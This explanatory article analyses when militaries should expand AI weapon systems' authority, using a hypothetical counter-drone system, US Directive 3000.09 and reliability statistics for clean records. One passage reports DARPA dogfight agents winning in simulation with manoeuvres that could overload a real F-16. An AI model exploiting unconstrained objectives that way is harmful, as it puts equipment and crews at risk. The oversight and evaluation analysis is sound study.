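# When armed forces should give AI systems more decision-making authority: evidence, trust and the risk of gradual expansion

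## What it means to give a machine more authority

Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves are older than the current wave of AI. Engineers developed the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, two automatic systems for defending warships at close range, in the 1970s. They contain no AI, but Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* finds that they meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon because, once a crew switches them on, they search for, track and fire at incoming threats. Newer systems use AI to recognise drones or vehicles in sensor data, guide munitions and propose targets to commanders. Armed forces that have run such a system for years under human supervision face the question of whether its record justifies letting it make more decisions by itself.

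An AI system's authority is what it is allowed to decide, as distinct from what engineers have made it technically able to do. Commanders and officials set that authority, and they can sometimes widen it overnight without any change to the software. Most disputes centre on the decision to carry out an engagement, which is an attack by a weapon on one target.

### A counter-drone system at an air base

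A hypothetical air base has a counter-drone system made up of radar, cameras, software that classifies what the sensors detect, and small interceptors that destroy drones by flying into them. For three years the system has worked under operator approval, meaning that it proposes an engagement and acts only if a person agrees. Nobody has observed a serious error in that time.

The base commander is considering two further steps because an operator may not have time to approve each launch. Under operator veto, the system would launch an interceptor unless a person stopped it in time. Under unsupervised operation, it would select and engage drones with no person able to approve or stop each engagement. It would do this only inside a fixed zone over the fuel depot, which the base keeps clear of its own aircraft. Suppose twenty small drones approach together at 30 metres a second. They cross the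 last three kilometres in 100 seconds, which leaves the operator five seconds for each proposal.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that unauthorised drones have recently appeared over US bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. In a memorandum of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum covers how fast people may buy, field and use the equipment, but leaves open how much the equipment may decide. Commanders who read it will still learn that headquarters intends to count failures to act as mistakes.

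### Authority has more than one dimension

A machine's authority has several parts, and an armed force can change one without changing the others, although people often describe autonomy as a single scale from manual to automatic. The first part is the system's function, which may include detecting objects, selecting which of them to attack, carrying out the attack, or only some of these. The second is the class of target, which might be limited to small quadcopters or include anything that flies below 150 metres. The third and fourth are the area in which the system may act and how long its authority lasts. The fifth is the power a person has over each engagement, which may be to approve it beforehand or to veto it.

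*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, reaches a similar breakdown by examining how people keep control. It lists limits on the weapon's target type, task, time, area and effects, changes to its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and human supervision. It calls for limits because the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so whoever switches it on does not know or choose exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

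Tightly limiting any one setting restores some of that knowledge. If the air base arms its system for one hour in the closed zone over the fuel depot, the commander still doesn't know which drone it will shoot down, but she knows where and when it can do so, and she has ruled out most of the things it could hit by mistake.

Two old weapons show how much the settings matter. The Phalanx selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators set minimum and maximum values for the speed and approach angle of anything it may fire at, and they watch it in real time. Schraagen notes that it will still destroy a friendly object that fits the profile. The Harpy, an Israeli munition of the early 1990s, also selects and engages targets by itself. Its operators release it into a general area, where it flies a search pattern until it finds an enemy radar and dives on it. The two weapons perform the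 same functions but differ greatly in the area and time over which they operate, and in what a commander knows when she activates them.

A request for "more autonomy" is incomplete unless it specifies where the system will operate, for how long and under what supervision. Letting a system run unsupervised for an hour in an empty zone arguably gives it less authority than letting it act for a year across the whole surrounding district subject to an operator's veto, even though a person monitors it in the second case.

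### The categories of Directive 3000.09

The US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definitions that follow come from the 2023 version.

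A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

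The supervised category is part of the autonomous one, although people usually present the three categories as separate levels. Schraagen insists that a stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. The difference is whether the system selects targets on its own. At the air base, moving from approval to veto therefore crosses the main line in US policy, between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, while moving from veto to unsupervised operation does not. The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the operator does nothing.

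| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Nearest category in the directive | At the air base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approval | No engagement | Semi-autonomous | The operator confirms each drone before an interceptor launches |
| Operator veto | The engagement goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | An interceptor launches after a countdown unless the operator cancels |
| Unsupervised operation | The engagement goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it | Autonomous, without supervision | Interceptors launch on their own inside the fixed zone |

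Academic writers tend to speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones.

A system can count as semi-autonomous without a human approving every step. A homing missile that finds its target after launch qualifies if the operator picked that target beforehand, even though nobody approves the final dive. One approval can also cover several engagements. The Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but not a whole model of aircraft. On that wording, an operator who approves "the twelve drones now crossing the north fence" is still running a semi-autonomous system, and one who approves "any quadcopter tonight" probably is not. It is less clear whether the first approval still applies if the twelve drones scatter. Just Security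 describes the same problem with tanks. A commander sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the formation breaks up. The directive does not firmly settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

US policy does not require a person in the loop, although officials may imply that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor uses the phrase "in the loop". The standard in the 2023 text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department exempts from its senior review supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attack.

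Military doctrine may also be moving toward operator veto. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg had seen. The revision contrasts present practice, in which a person initiates an action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The future arrangement is close to operator veto. The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise anything by itself. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

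### Able to act alone, but not allowed to

The Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril, shows the gap between ability and authority. Some versions carry explosives. By Just Security's account, the drones can recognise and track targets, coordinate with each other and complete a whole mission while an operator supervises and can intervene. Used that way, they would be under operator veto. But in the field the operator reportedly has to make the final call on each target, which is operator approval. When Intelligencer asked Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens whether a person at the other end decides, he answered "absolutely" (*Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*, 2023).

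Just Security attributes the limit on the Altius drone to both system design and standard operating procedure, and mentions other weapons that forces keep semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The difference matters because a new order is enough to remove a limit that is only in the procedure, while removing one in the design means changing the software and presumably testing the change. The public evidence does not show how much of the Altius limit is of each kind, so the drone is only a partial example of restriction by policy.

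The Altius's ability is also uncertain, because most public information about it comes from Anduril, the company that sells it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, "despite the marketing noise", though Russia's V2U has come closest. Reuters, as quoted by Semafor, reported that some of Anduril's drones performed worse in testing and combat than the company claimed, though these may not have included the Altius. A force that requires operator approval for such a weapon may be showing restraint, or it may know that the weapon isn't good enough yet.

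The directive's wording does not make clear how to classify a weapon like this. It defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous ones by what their makers *intend*, and a restricted Altius could meet both definitions. Just Security resolves this by reading "can" as "able and authorized". The Department of Defense classifies weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, so the intended modes seem to matter more than the mode in use. The air-base system would therefore be classified as autonomous as soon as someone planned a veto mode for it.

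### When a person signs and the software decides

So far authority has meant formal permission. Software can also hold authority in practice while a person formally makes every decision.

At the air base under operator approval, the sensors might register 300 objects on an ordinary night, mostly birds, plus a police helicopter and a few hobby drones. The software discards 290 and shows the operator the other ten, so the software alone decides about the 290. If one of those was carrying a bomb, no person had a chance to catch the error before the bomb reached the fuel depot. The software also chooses the order, label and picture she sees for each of the ten. If she has five seconds and no other source of information, her agreement adds very little. Her actual authority depends on whether she could have found reasons to answer differently.

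The Department of Defense's directive covers only some of the ways to give a machine more authority. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon cue and prioritise targets as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them, and it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A program that proposes targets or plans to a headquarters can therefore fall outside it. The gap is wider for agentic systems, which plan and carry out many steps toward a goal and are usually built on a language model. According to Just Security, it is unclear where these systems fit in the Pentagon's categories.

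CSIS wants to close the gap by treating the software itself as a weapon system, because the software increasingly makes the decision to strike and the drone only carries it out. Its proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would include software that directs drones by itself. Read strictly, it would still exclude the air-base case, because a person intervenes for five seconds.

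One reasonable reply is that targeting was never one person's decision. Schraagen recalls that in drone operations over Afghanistan, a "customer" elsewhere designated the targets, not the crews who flew the aircraft, and that the full process can involve hundreds of people over months. He expects AI to change certain tasks in that process without taking it over. This is plausible where many people handle a proposal and have time to check it, but it is less reassuring in the fuel depot case, where one person handles the proposal in a few seconds.

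### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether operators accept a system's proposals is a separate question from whether they should. Trustworthiness is how well a system performs under stated conditions, and trust is a person's willingness to depend on it. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See used "calibration" to mean the match between trust and trustworthiness. Calibrated trust is neither higher nor lower than the system's performance warrants.

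The "stated conditions" matter because a system's accuracy can change with them. If the air-base software classified 99 of 100 objects correctly on clear days and 80 of 100 in fog, an operator who accepted every proposal would trust it about the right amount on clear days and too much in fog. A colleague who double-checked everything would trust it too little on clear days and use seconds that the base might not have. Neither could calibrate their trust without knowing the operating conditions, meaning the places, targets, opponents, weather and communications for which someone has shown how the system performs.

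Trust is also distinct from authority. A commander may trust the system and still withhold the veto mode because a single error could do too much harm. Or the commander may grant that mode without much trust in the system because a swarm is coming and the operator cannot keep up. People disagree about whether trust in a system's reliability is the right kind of trust for a decision to kill.

### The comparison with a junior officer

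Armies already widen people's authority step by step. A new lieutenant leads a small unit under a company commander's supervision. Good reports, further courses and time bring a larger unit and looser orders, though a superior can take the command away after a bad failure. Authority can grow through a wider task, a larger area or longer stretches without supervision. A good three-year record may not justify widening the counter-drone system's authority in the way it would a lieutenant's.

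But the method works on lieutenants partly because they have careers to lose and can face a court martial. Those stakes give them a reason to be careful when nobody is watching, and give their superiors a reason to expect that they will be. A machine has no career to lose and no punishment to fear. Stephens raises the same difficulty in his Intelligencer interview, saying that people want someone to hold responsible and that with a machine it is unclear whom to blame. If the system at the air base fired wrongly while unsupervised, the blame would have to fall on whoever widened its authority or on the manufacturer, neither of whom would have been at the screen.

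Software also differs from lieutenants in that every copy has the same blind spots. Lieutenants vary, so one officer's blind spot endangers one unit. But if forty bases run the same software, an opponent who discovers at one base that a certain paint scheme or flight path gets a drone past the classifier can use it at the other thirty-nine the next night. Unlike an army correcting its lieutenants, the manufacturer can repair every copy with one update.

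## What a clean record proves

The base commander's best argument for widening the counter-drone system's authority is its clean record, a run of uses in which nobody observed a serious error. A good system would produce such a record, but a mediocre one could too if it were lucky, which becomes less likely as the run gets longer.

### From zero errors to an upper limit

Suppose a system has the same probability p of hitting the wrong object in every engagement, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Its chance of getting through n engagements without an error is then (1 − p)^n. A system with a true error rate of 1% would get through 100 engagements without an error about 37% of the time, so 100 error-free engagements are weak evidence against a rate that high. It would get through 300 without an error only about 5% of the time.

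Statisticians usually work backwards from the observed run to the error rate p that would have given it a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would make the run even less likely, so 3/n serves as an upper limit at 95% confidence.

Suppose the air base kept full logs of its latest 600 proposed engagements. The operator rejected 12 and the system carried out the other 588, with no known error. By the rule of three (3/588 = 0.51%), the error rate is probably no higher than about 0.5%. If the base expects 2,000 proposals a year, there could still be about ten wrong engagements in that time.

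*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what one believed about the system beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out that after any period without a failure, an observer with no prior belief should give even odds that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. At the air base, 588 clean engagements would therefore leave an even chance of an error in the next 588, which the base would get through in under four months.

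### When the required record is too long

The upper limit falls slowly, because each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many clean uses. For the most demanding systems, the totals become impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side. Testers would also have to check whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

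*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, makes similar calculations for self-driving cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about them. Measuring how safe the cars are also becomes harder as they get safer.

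The air base is in an easier position because it does not need an error rate of one in a billion. Showing a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean engagements, or eighteen months of proposals. Showing 0.01% takes 30,000, or fifteen years. Forty bases with the same software could reach 30,000 in under five months by pooling their records, provided that the bases are alike in everything that affects the system's accuracy. This shortcut is not available for a weapon that rarely fires. A ship-defence gun's whole combat history might be ten clean engagements, which are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

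Littlewood and Strigini suggest another approach, designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which operators could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The closed zone over the fuel depot similarly protects the base's own aircraft without anyone having to prove anything about the classifier.

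### Bringing in earlier evidence

Commanders seldom start from complete ignorance, because engineers have simulated a system, checked parts of its design and tried it on a range before it arrives at a base. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants high assurance after a feasible amount of testing must begin with strong beliefs from sources like these, but they were not optimistic about finding sources that could support such beliefs. If a manufacturer's last five systems all met their reliability targets, someone who began with no knowledge of the manufacturer could apply their formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. It gives the next system a 6/7, or 86%, chance of meeting its target, assuming it is similar to the old ones.

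Bayesian statistics combines earlier beliefs with a record. The assessor starts with a probability for every possible error rate and revises those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can honestly assign all of those starting probabilities. An engineer may have grounds for saying "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 0.1%", but not for saying how the remaining 10% is spread across higher rates. Software will accept a curve chosen for convenience, and when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

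In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the starting beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of choosing a full probability curve for convenience. The method then considers every curve that fits those beliefs and uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain failures.

With a clean record, the worst case has a simple form. If the system is good, it only just meets its goal, so it gets as little credit as possible for the clean run. If it is bad, its error rate is only just above the limit that the assessor wants to claim, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from a good one. Write θ for the assessor's confidence beforehand that the error rate is no higher than the goal ε, and p for the limit to be claimed. After n clean uses, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most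 p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this formula to the 588 clean engagements, with an engineering goal of 0.1%.

| Confidence beforehand that the error rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 0.2% | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 54% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

The 588 engagements raise a sceptic's confidence in the 0.5% claim from 10% to 54%, but they add very little support for the 0.2% claim. An assessor who ends up 94% confident in the 0.2% claim started at 90%, so almost all of her confidence came from whatever persuaded her before the record began. No clean record, however long, supports a claim stricter than the goal itself unless the assessor has separate grounds for believing that claim.

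Prior evidence can shorten or lengthen the required record. The RAND study required 275 million miles. For the same claim, Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor needs 69 million miles if she starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if she starts out only 10% confident.

Under this method, a single failure can greatly reduce the assessor's confidence. Suppose she had also assumed that no system of this kind can do better than one error in 10,000, and the 589th engagement hits the wrong object. Her confidence in the 0.5% limit falls from 99% to 76% if she started at 90%, and from 91% to 26% if she started at 50%.

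To justify starting at 90%, Zhao and colleagues point to simulation and, more convincingly, to a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means because it contains no machine learning. At the air base, this could be a separate circuit that blocks any launch at an object with a friendly transponder signal. The circuit would justify confidence about friendly aircraft, but not about birds. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) warns that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". An assessor who takes a manufacturer's safety analysis at face value could therefore enter 90% where 50% would be generous, and the formula cannot correct for that.

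### Whose record it is

All of this concerns the 588 engagements that went ahead. The 12 that the operator rejected matter more to the commander's decision.

Suppose later checks show that the operator was right about nine of them, which were birds, hobby drones and, once, the police helicopter. The other three were hostile drones that she should have let the system attack. Without her, the system would have launched at all 600 objects and been wrong nine times, an error rate of 1.5%. At 2,000 proposals a year, that is 30 wrong engagements. Because nine errors is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.8%, or 14 to 57 wrong engagements a year.

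So the same logs give an upper limit of 0.5% for the machine and operator together and a best estimate of 1.5% for the machine alone. A record earned under supervision reflects the work of both, and using it as evidence for unsupervised operation credits the machine with nine corrections that a person made.

The record is also weak evidence about the operator, because she had only nine known chances to let a wrong engagement through. Someone who misses a quarter of the machine's errors would still catch nine in a row about 7% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on her miss rate is 28%. The commander relies on her to catch these errors, and the team's clean record may be partly due to luck in her doing so.

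Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock note that test cars almost always had a trained operator at the wheel, and that developers analysed incidents afterwards to work out what the car would have done without intervention. California requires companies to report each "disengagement", when control passes from the car to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues say it is wrong and potentially dangerous to treat a falling number of disengagements as proof that the cars are getting safer. The number depends on the driver as well as the software, and a company can improve it without improving safety. Similarly, if the operator at the air base rejects only four of the next 600 proposals, the classifier may have improved or she may have stopped looking closely.

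### Logging choices that the machine did not carry out

The base could calculate the 1.5% only because it had recorded the rejected proposals and somebody had found out what the objects were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proper log of this kind for a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned move. The log records the software version, sensor input, conditions and monitor's output for each decision. A reviewer then decides what the right output would have been, using a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on how sure the monitor was.

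The reviewer can see what happened when the monitor let the car proceed, but when it intervened, the reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A car that brakes and stays safe may not have needed to brake. The reconstruction uses data recorded before the intervention and has to include how other drivers might have responded, and its result depends on the model used.

The air base has an advantage here because an object's identity doesn't depend on whether anyone launches at it. The reviewer needs to find out what the object was and can skip most of the simulation. This only works if the object can be identified after it has left. A police helicopter's crew can be reached by phone, but a small quadcopter that turned back at the fence may never get a reliable label. The reviewer may then be tempted to use the label that the operator or the software had already chosen.

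The log also needs to record false alarms and missed threats separately. Salako and Muhammad show that merging them can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. In their example, a monitor makes enough clean decisions to earn 95% confidence and then makes one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further clean decisions will restore that confidence. But an assessor with the same general prior evidence may never regain it if the log also records which kind of error occurred.

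This happens because her evidence covered only the total error rate, so it didn't rule out that a good monitor's rare mistakes are almost all missed threats. If they are, a single false alarm shows that the monitor isn't a good one. The vaguer log doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so it leaves out this reason for doubt. An assessor can avoid the problem with separate evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of error at some minimum rate. The result is a mathematical worst case with illustrative targets, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to a weapon, but recording the two kinds of error separately takes little effort.

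Even a careful log of proposals has large gaps. It records only what the software proposed, so it leaves out any threat the classifier discarded. To estimate missed threats, the base would have to store the raw sensor data and have people review a sample of the discarded objects. A good operator also prevents some bad proposals, for instance by switching a sensor off when geese settle on the runway, and these leave no rejection to count. Engagements also affect one another. If the system had launched at the helicopter, it would have had one interceptor fewer for the next drone, and no log can show how the pilot would have reacted. So nine errors in 600 is better read as the minimum the machine would make acting alone.

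### Repeated conditions and hidden errors

The 3/n calculation assumes that each engagement has the same, independent chance of error. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one participant concedes that assumptions like this are normally wrong but defends the calculation because a claim that fails even when every condition favours it is too strong. The participant adds that people still announce high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence. This is a sensible use of the bound, since it can refute a claim more easily than it can establish one.

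When drones arrive in groups, the trials aren't independent. If the 588 engagements came from about 30 raids, each with one model of drone flying in one kind of weather, then a classifier that got the first drone of a raid right would probably get the rest right too. The base would have closer to 30 trials than 588, and the limit would be 3/30, so as many as one raid in ten could go wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this. Its model gives a separate probability to a failure that directly follows another failure, so an assessor can check how much her conclusion depends on independence. New places and opponents who adapt violate the independence assumption more severely.

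A clean record also means only that nobody discovered an error, and a force may never learn that a target it destroyed was civilian. If investigators find half of all wrong engagements, the limit after 588 engagements without a known error is 1% instead of 0.5%. If they find one in ten, the limit is about 5%.

Both fractions are plausible. The RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that Americans may leave 25% of traffic injuries and 60% of crashes unreported, even though these happen on public roads, among people who have insurance and can call the police. Their adjusted crash rate is twice the reported one. At the air base, wreckage lands on or near the site, where somebody can inspect it. After a strike far behind enemy lines, the people who know who was in the vehicle may be dead or unable to reach the force that fired. That force also decides how hard to look, and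 a record of zero errors is much weaker evidence when a unit examines none of the wrecks than when it examines them all.

Removing the operator makes this worse, because she also noticed the machine's mistakes. She caught the nine wrong proposals before launch. Without her, someone would have to find those errors afterwards by examining the debris. The known error rate could therefore fall after the base extends the system's authority, even if the true rate triples.

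### What an update leaves of the record

Calculating a limit from the record also assumes that the software did not change. Manufacturers update classifiers often, sometimes because an operator caught a mistake. On the strict view, each update resets the count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same software version, and that every version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own. If the air base updated its classifier after the first 400 of the 588 engagements, only 188 would count for the current version, and the limit would rise to 1.6%.

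An updated version that fixes a known fault is often at least as good as the old one, but Littlewood and Strigini give reasons not to assume so. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. They also cite evidence that, after a long history of fixes, some large systems reach a point where the next change is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

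Reliability gains slow well before that point, because testing exposes the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program until it met an aircraft-grade requirement. Engineers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

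Engineers can fit a curve to a history of failures and fixes to predict how the next version will perform. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 51 months of data from Waymo, the self-driving company, covering 528 disengagements. Most of the models gave predictions that were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the researchers could measure and correct this bias. The corrected models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but they can't support a safety decision, because the latest change may have broken the trend and the model won't reflect this until the next failure.

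Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor give the old record partial credit as prior evidence. Suppose the base again wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.5%. With no credit for the old version, the classical calculation requires 598 clean engagements. If the update was small and well isolated, an assessor might be 90% confident that the new version meets the 0.1% goal, and 187 would be enough. At 50% confidence she would need 734, and at 10%, perhaps after the manufacturer has retrained the whole classifier, 1,282. How much the old record counts therefore depends on the argument about what changed, and even a ten-year record doesn't help much if nobody can say what the retraining did.

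Salako and Muhammad mention recent methods for carrying evidence across a change, but these assume that the change was an improvement, which is what is in dispute for a retrained classifier. The base could replay the stored sensor data from the 600 proposals through the new version to see which ones it would still make. This is a good way to catch a gross fault before anyone relies on the update, but it proves less if the manufacturer retrained the classifier on those same 600 cases.

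Some use before the evidence is complete may be unavoidable. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises an argument by Bishop and colleagues that developers of self-driving cars will inevitably practise "confidence bootstrapping", which means starting to operate on a safety claim they haven't yet proved and letting safe operation raise their confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk to people in the meantime.

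### Weighing wrong engagements against missed threats

A commander can't decide what to do from the error rate alone, even if it is known exactly. A machine that makes mistakes more often than the team may still be the better choice if the operator can't keep up with a swarm.

To compare the arrangements, the commander needs to know how often, under each one, the system attacks something it shouldn't and how often a real threat gets past. The following figures are assumptions for every 1,000 objects that call for a decision.

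| Arrangement | Wrong engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approval | 1 (0.1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Machine alone | 15 (1.5%) | 10 (1%) |

Delegation adds 14 wrong engagements and prevents 30 missed threats, so it does less harm overall only if a wrong engagement is less than about 2.1 times (30 ÷ 14) as bad as a missed threat. A commander should therefore keep the operator if they think a wrong engagement is five times as bad, but delegate if they think the two are equally bad.

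Of the four rates, only the 1.5% comes straight from the logs. Its plausible range is 0.7% to 2.8%, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 5 down to 1.1. The team's 0.1% is compatible with the clean record, but 588 engagements can't establish it. If the team's true rate were 0.5%, the break-even point would be 3. The missed-threat rates have the weakest support, since they depend on how the operator copes with swarms and on drones that the software never proposed. If the machine alone missed 3% instead of 1%, delegation would be worthwhile only if a wrong engagement counted for less than about 0.7 of a missed threat.

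More data could narrow every one of those ranges, but no amount could supply the ratio of W to M, because that ratio expresses how much one harm matters compared with another. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a crew from the enemy conflicts with the simple design that would protect it from the system's own faults. Their observation doesn't show that the balance armed forces have tended to strike is correct, especially when a wrong engagement would hurt people outside the force who had no say.

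A single ratio also combines very different events. Shooting down a goose wastes an interceptor, while shooting down the police helicopter kills its crew. A missed drone may take photographs or set fire to the fuel depot. The commander can do better by estimating the harm from wrong engagements and missed threats separately for each place where she might extend the system's authority. Inside the closed zone over the depot, most wrong engagements would involve birds and stray hobby drones, and a missed threat could be a disaster, so the ratio may well be under 2.1. Over the public road outside the fence, debris can fall on traffic and an attacker has less to destroy, so the ratio is probably far higher, and the same 600 log entries would support keeping the operator.

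## What tests can show about conditions not yet met

The air base's log cannot show how many hostile drones the software discarded, and it has no cases from weather or tactics the base has never met. Tests can help with both, because testers know what they launched and can choose the conditions. If they fly 200 drones at the base and the software discards six, it has missed 3%. If they fly the same 200 in fog, they can see whether it misses more, which three years of clear weather would not have revealed. The value of these results depends on how closely the test resembles the use that follows.

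### From simulation to an opposing force

Armed forces usually test in stages that become more realistic and more expensive. In simulation, the software runs against a computer model of the world. The manufacturer of the air-base system could simulate 50,000 raids in a weekend, including ones too dangerous to stage for real, such as a swarm with a police helicopter in the middle. But if the simulated radar never produces the false echoes that come off a wet metal roof, no number of runs will show how the classifier handles them.

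Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers connect the computer that will go into the field to simulated radar signals, which exposes faults in timing, memory and wiring. This stage is also useful for AI because developers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and the compressed version may classify some objects differently. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to consider that effect.

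Live trials test the whole system outdoors, often with a mixture of real and simulated elements. For instance, a real aircraft can dodge a simulated missile. The manufacturer's engineers are usually present, and everyone knows roughly what to expect.

In operational tests, ordinary crews run the system as they would on deployment while an opposing force tries to beat it. Three soldiers with a few thousand dollars and orders to reach the fuel depot would probably try things the engineers had not listed, such as flying a drone behind a flock of geese.

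No stage can cover every combination of conditions. Six conditions with five settings each, such as five kinds of weather and five models of drone, give 15,625 combinations. Testers can choose 25 trials that include every *pair* of settings at least once. Those trials would trigger a fault that appears whenever fog coincides with one model of drone, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only when that drone also approaches at low altitude.

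### The X-62A, from simulator to dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that could fly a fighter in a dogfight, or combat within visual range. In August 2020, AI agents from several developers fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, flying billions of simulated engagements in which the training software rewarded moves that worked.

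Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots, but that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. A real F-16 might therefore not have survived some of the winning moves. The team added structural limits before live dogfights began.

In December 2022, four development teams loaded their software into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agency skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more. The opponents and weapons on these first flights were simulated, and a safety pilot sat on board. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the flights produced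 no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

Shield AI, one of the contractors, describes the same mismatch in *Autonomy for the World*. Its engineers responded by changing the software between flights, using comments from the test pilots. Across the programme's 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

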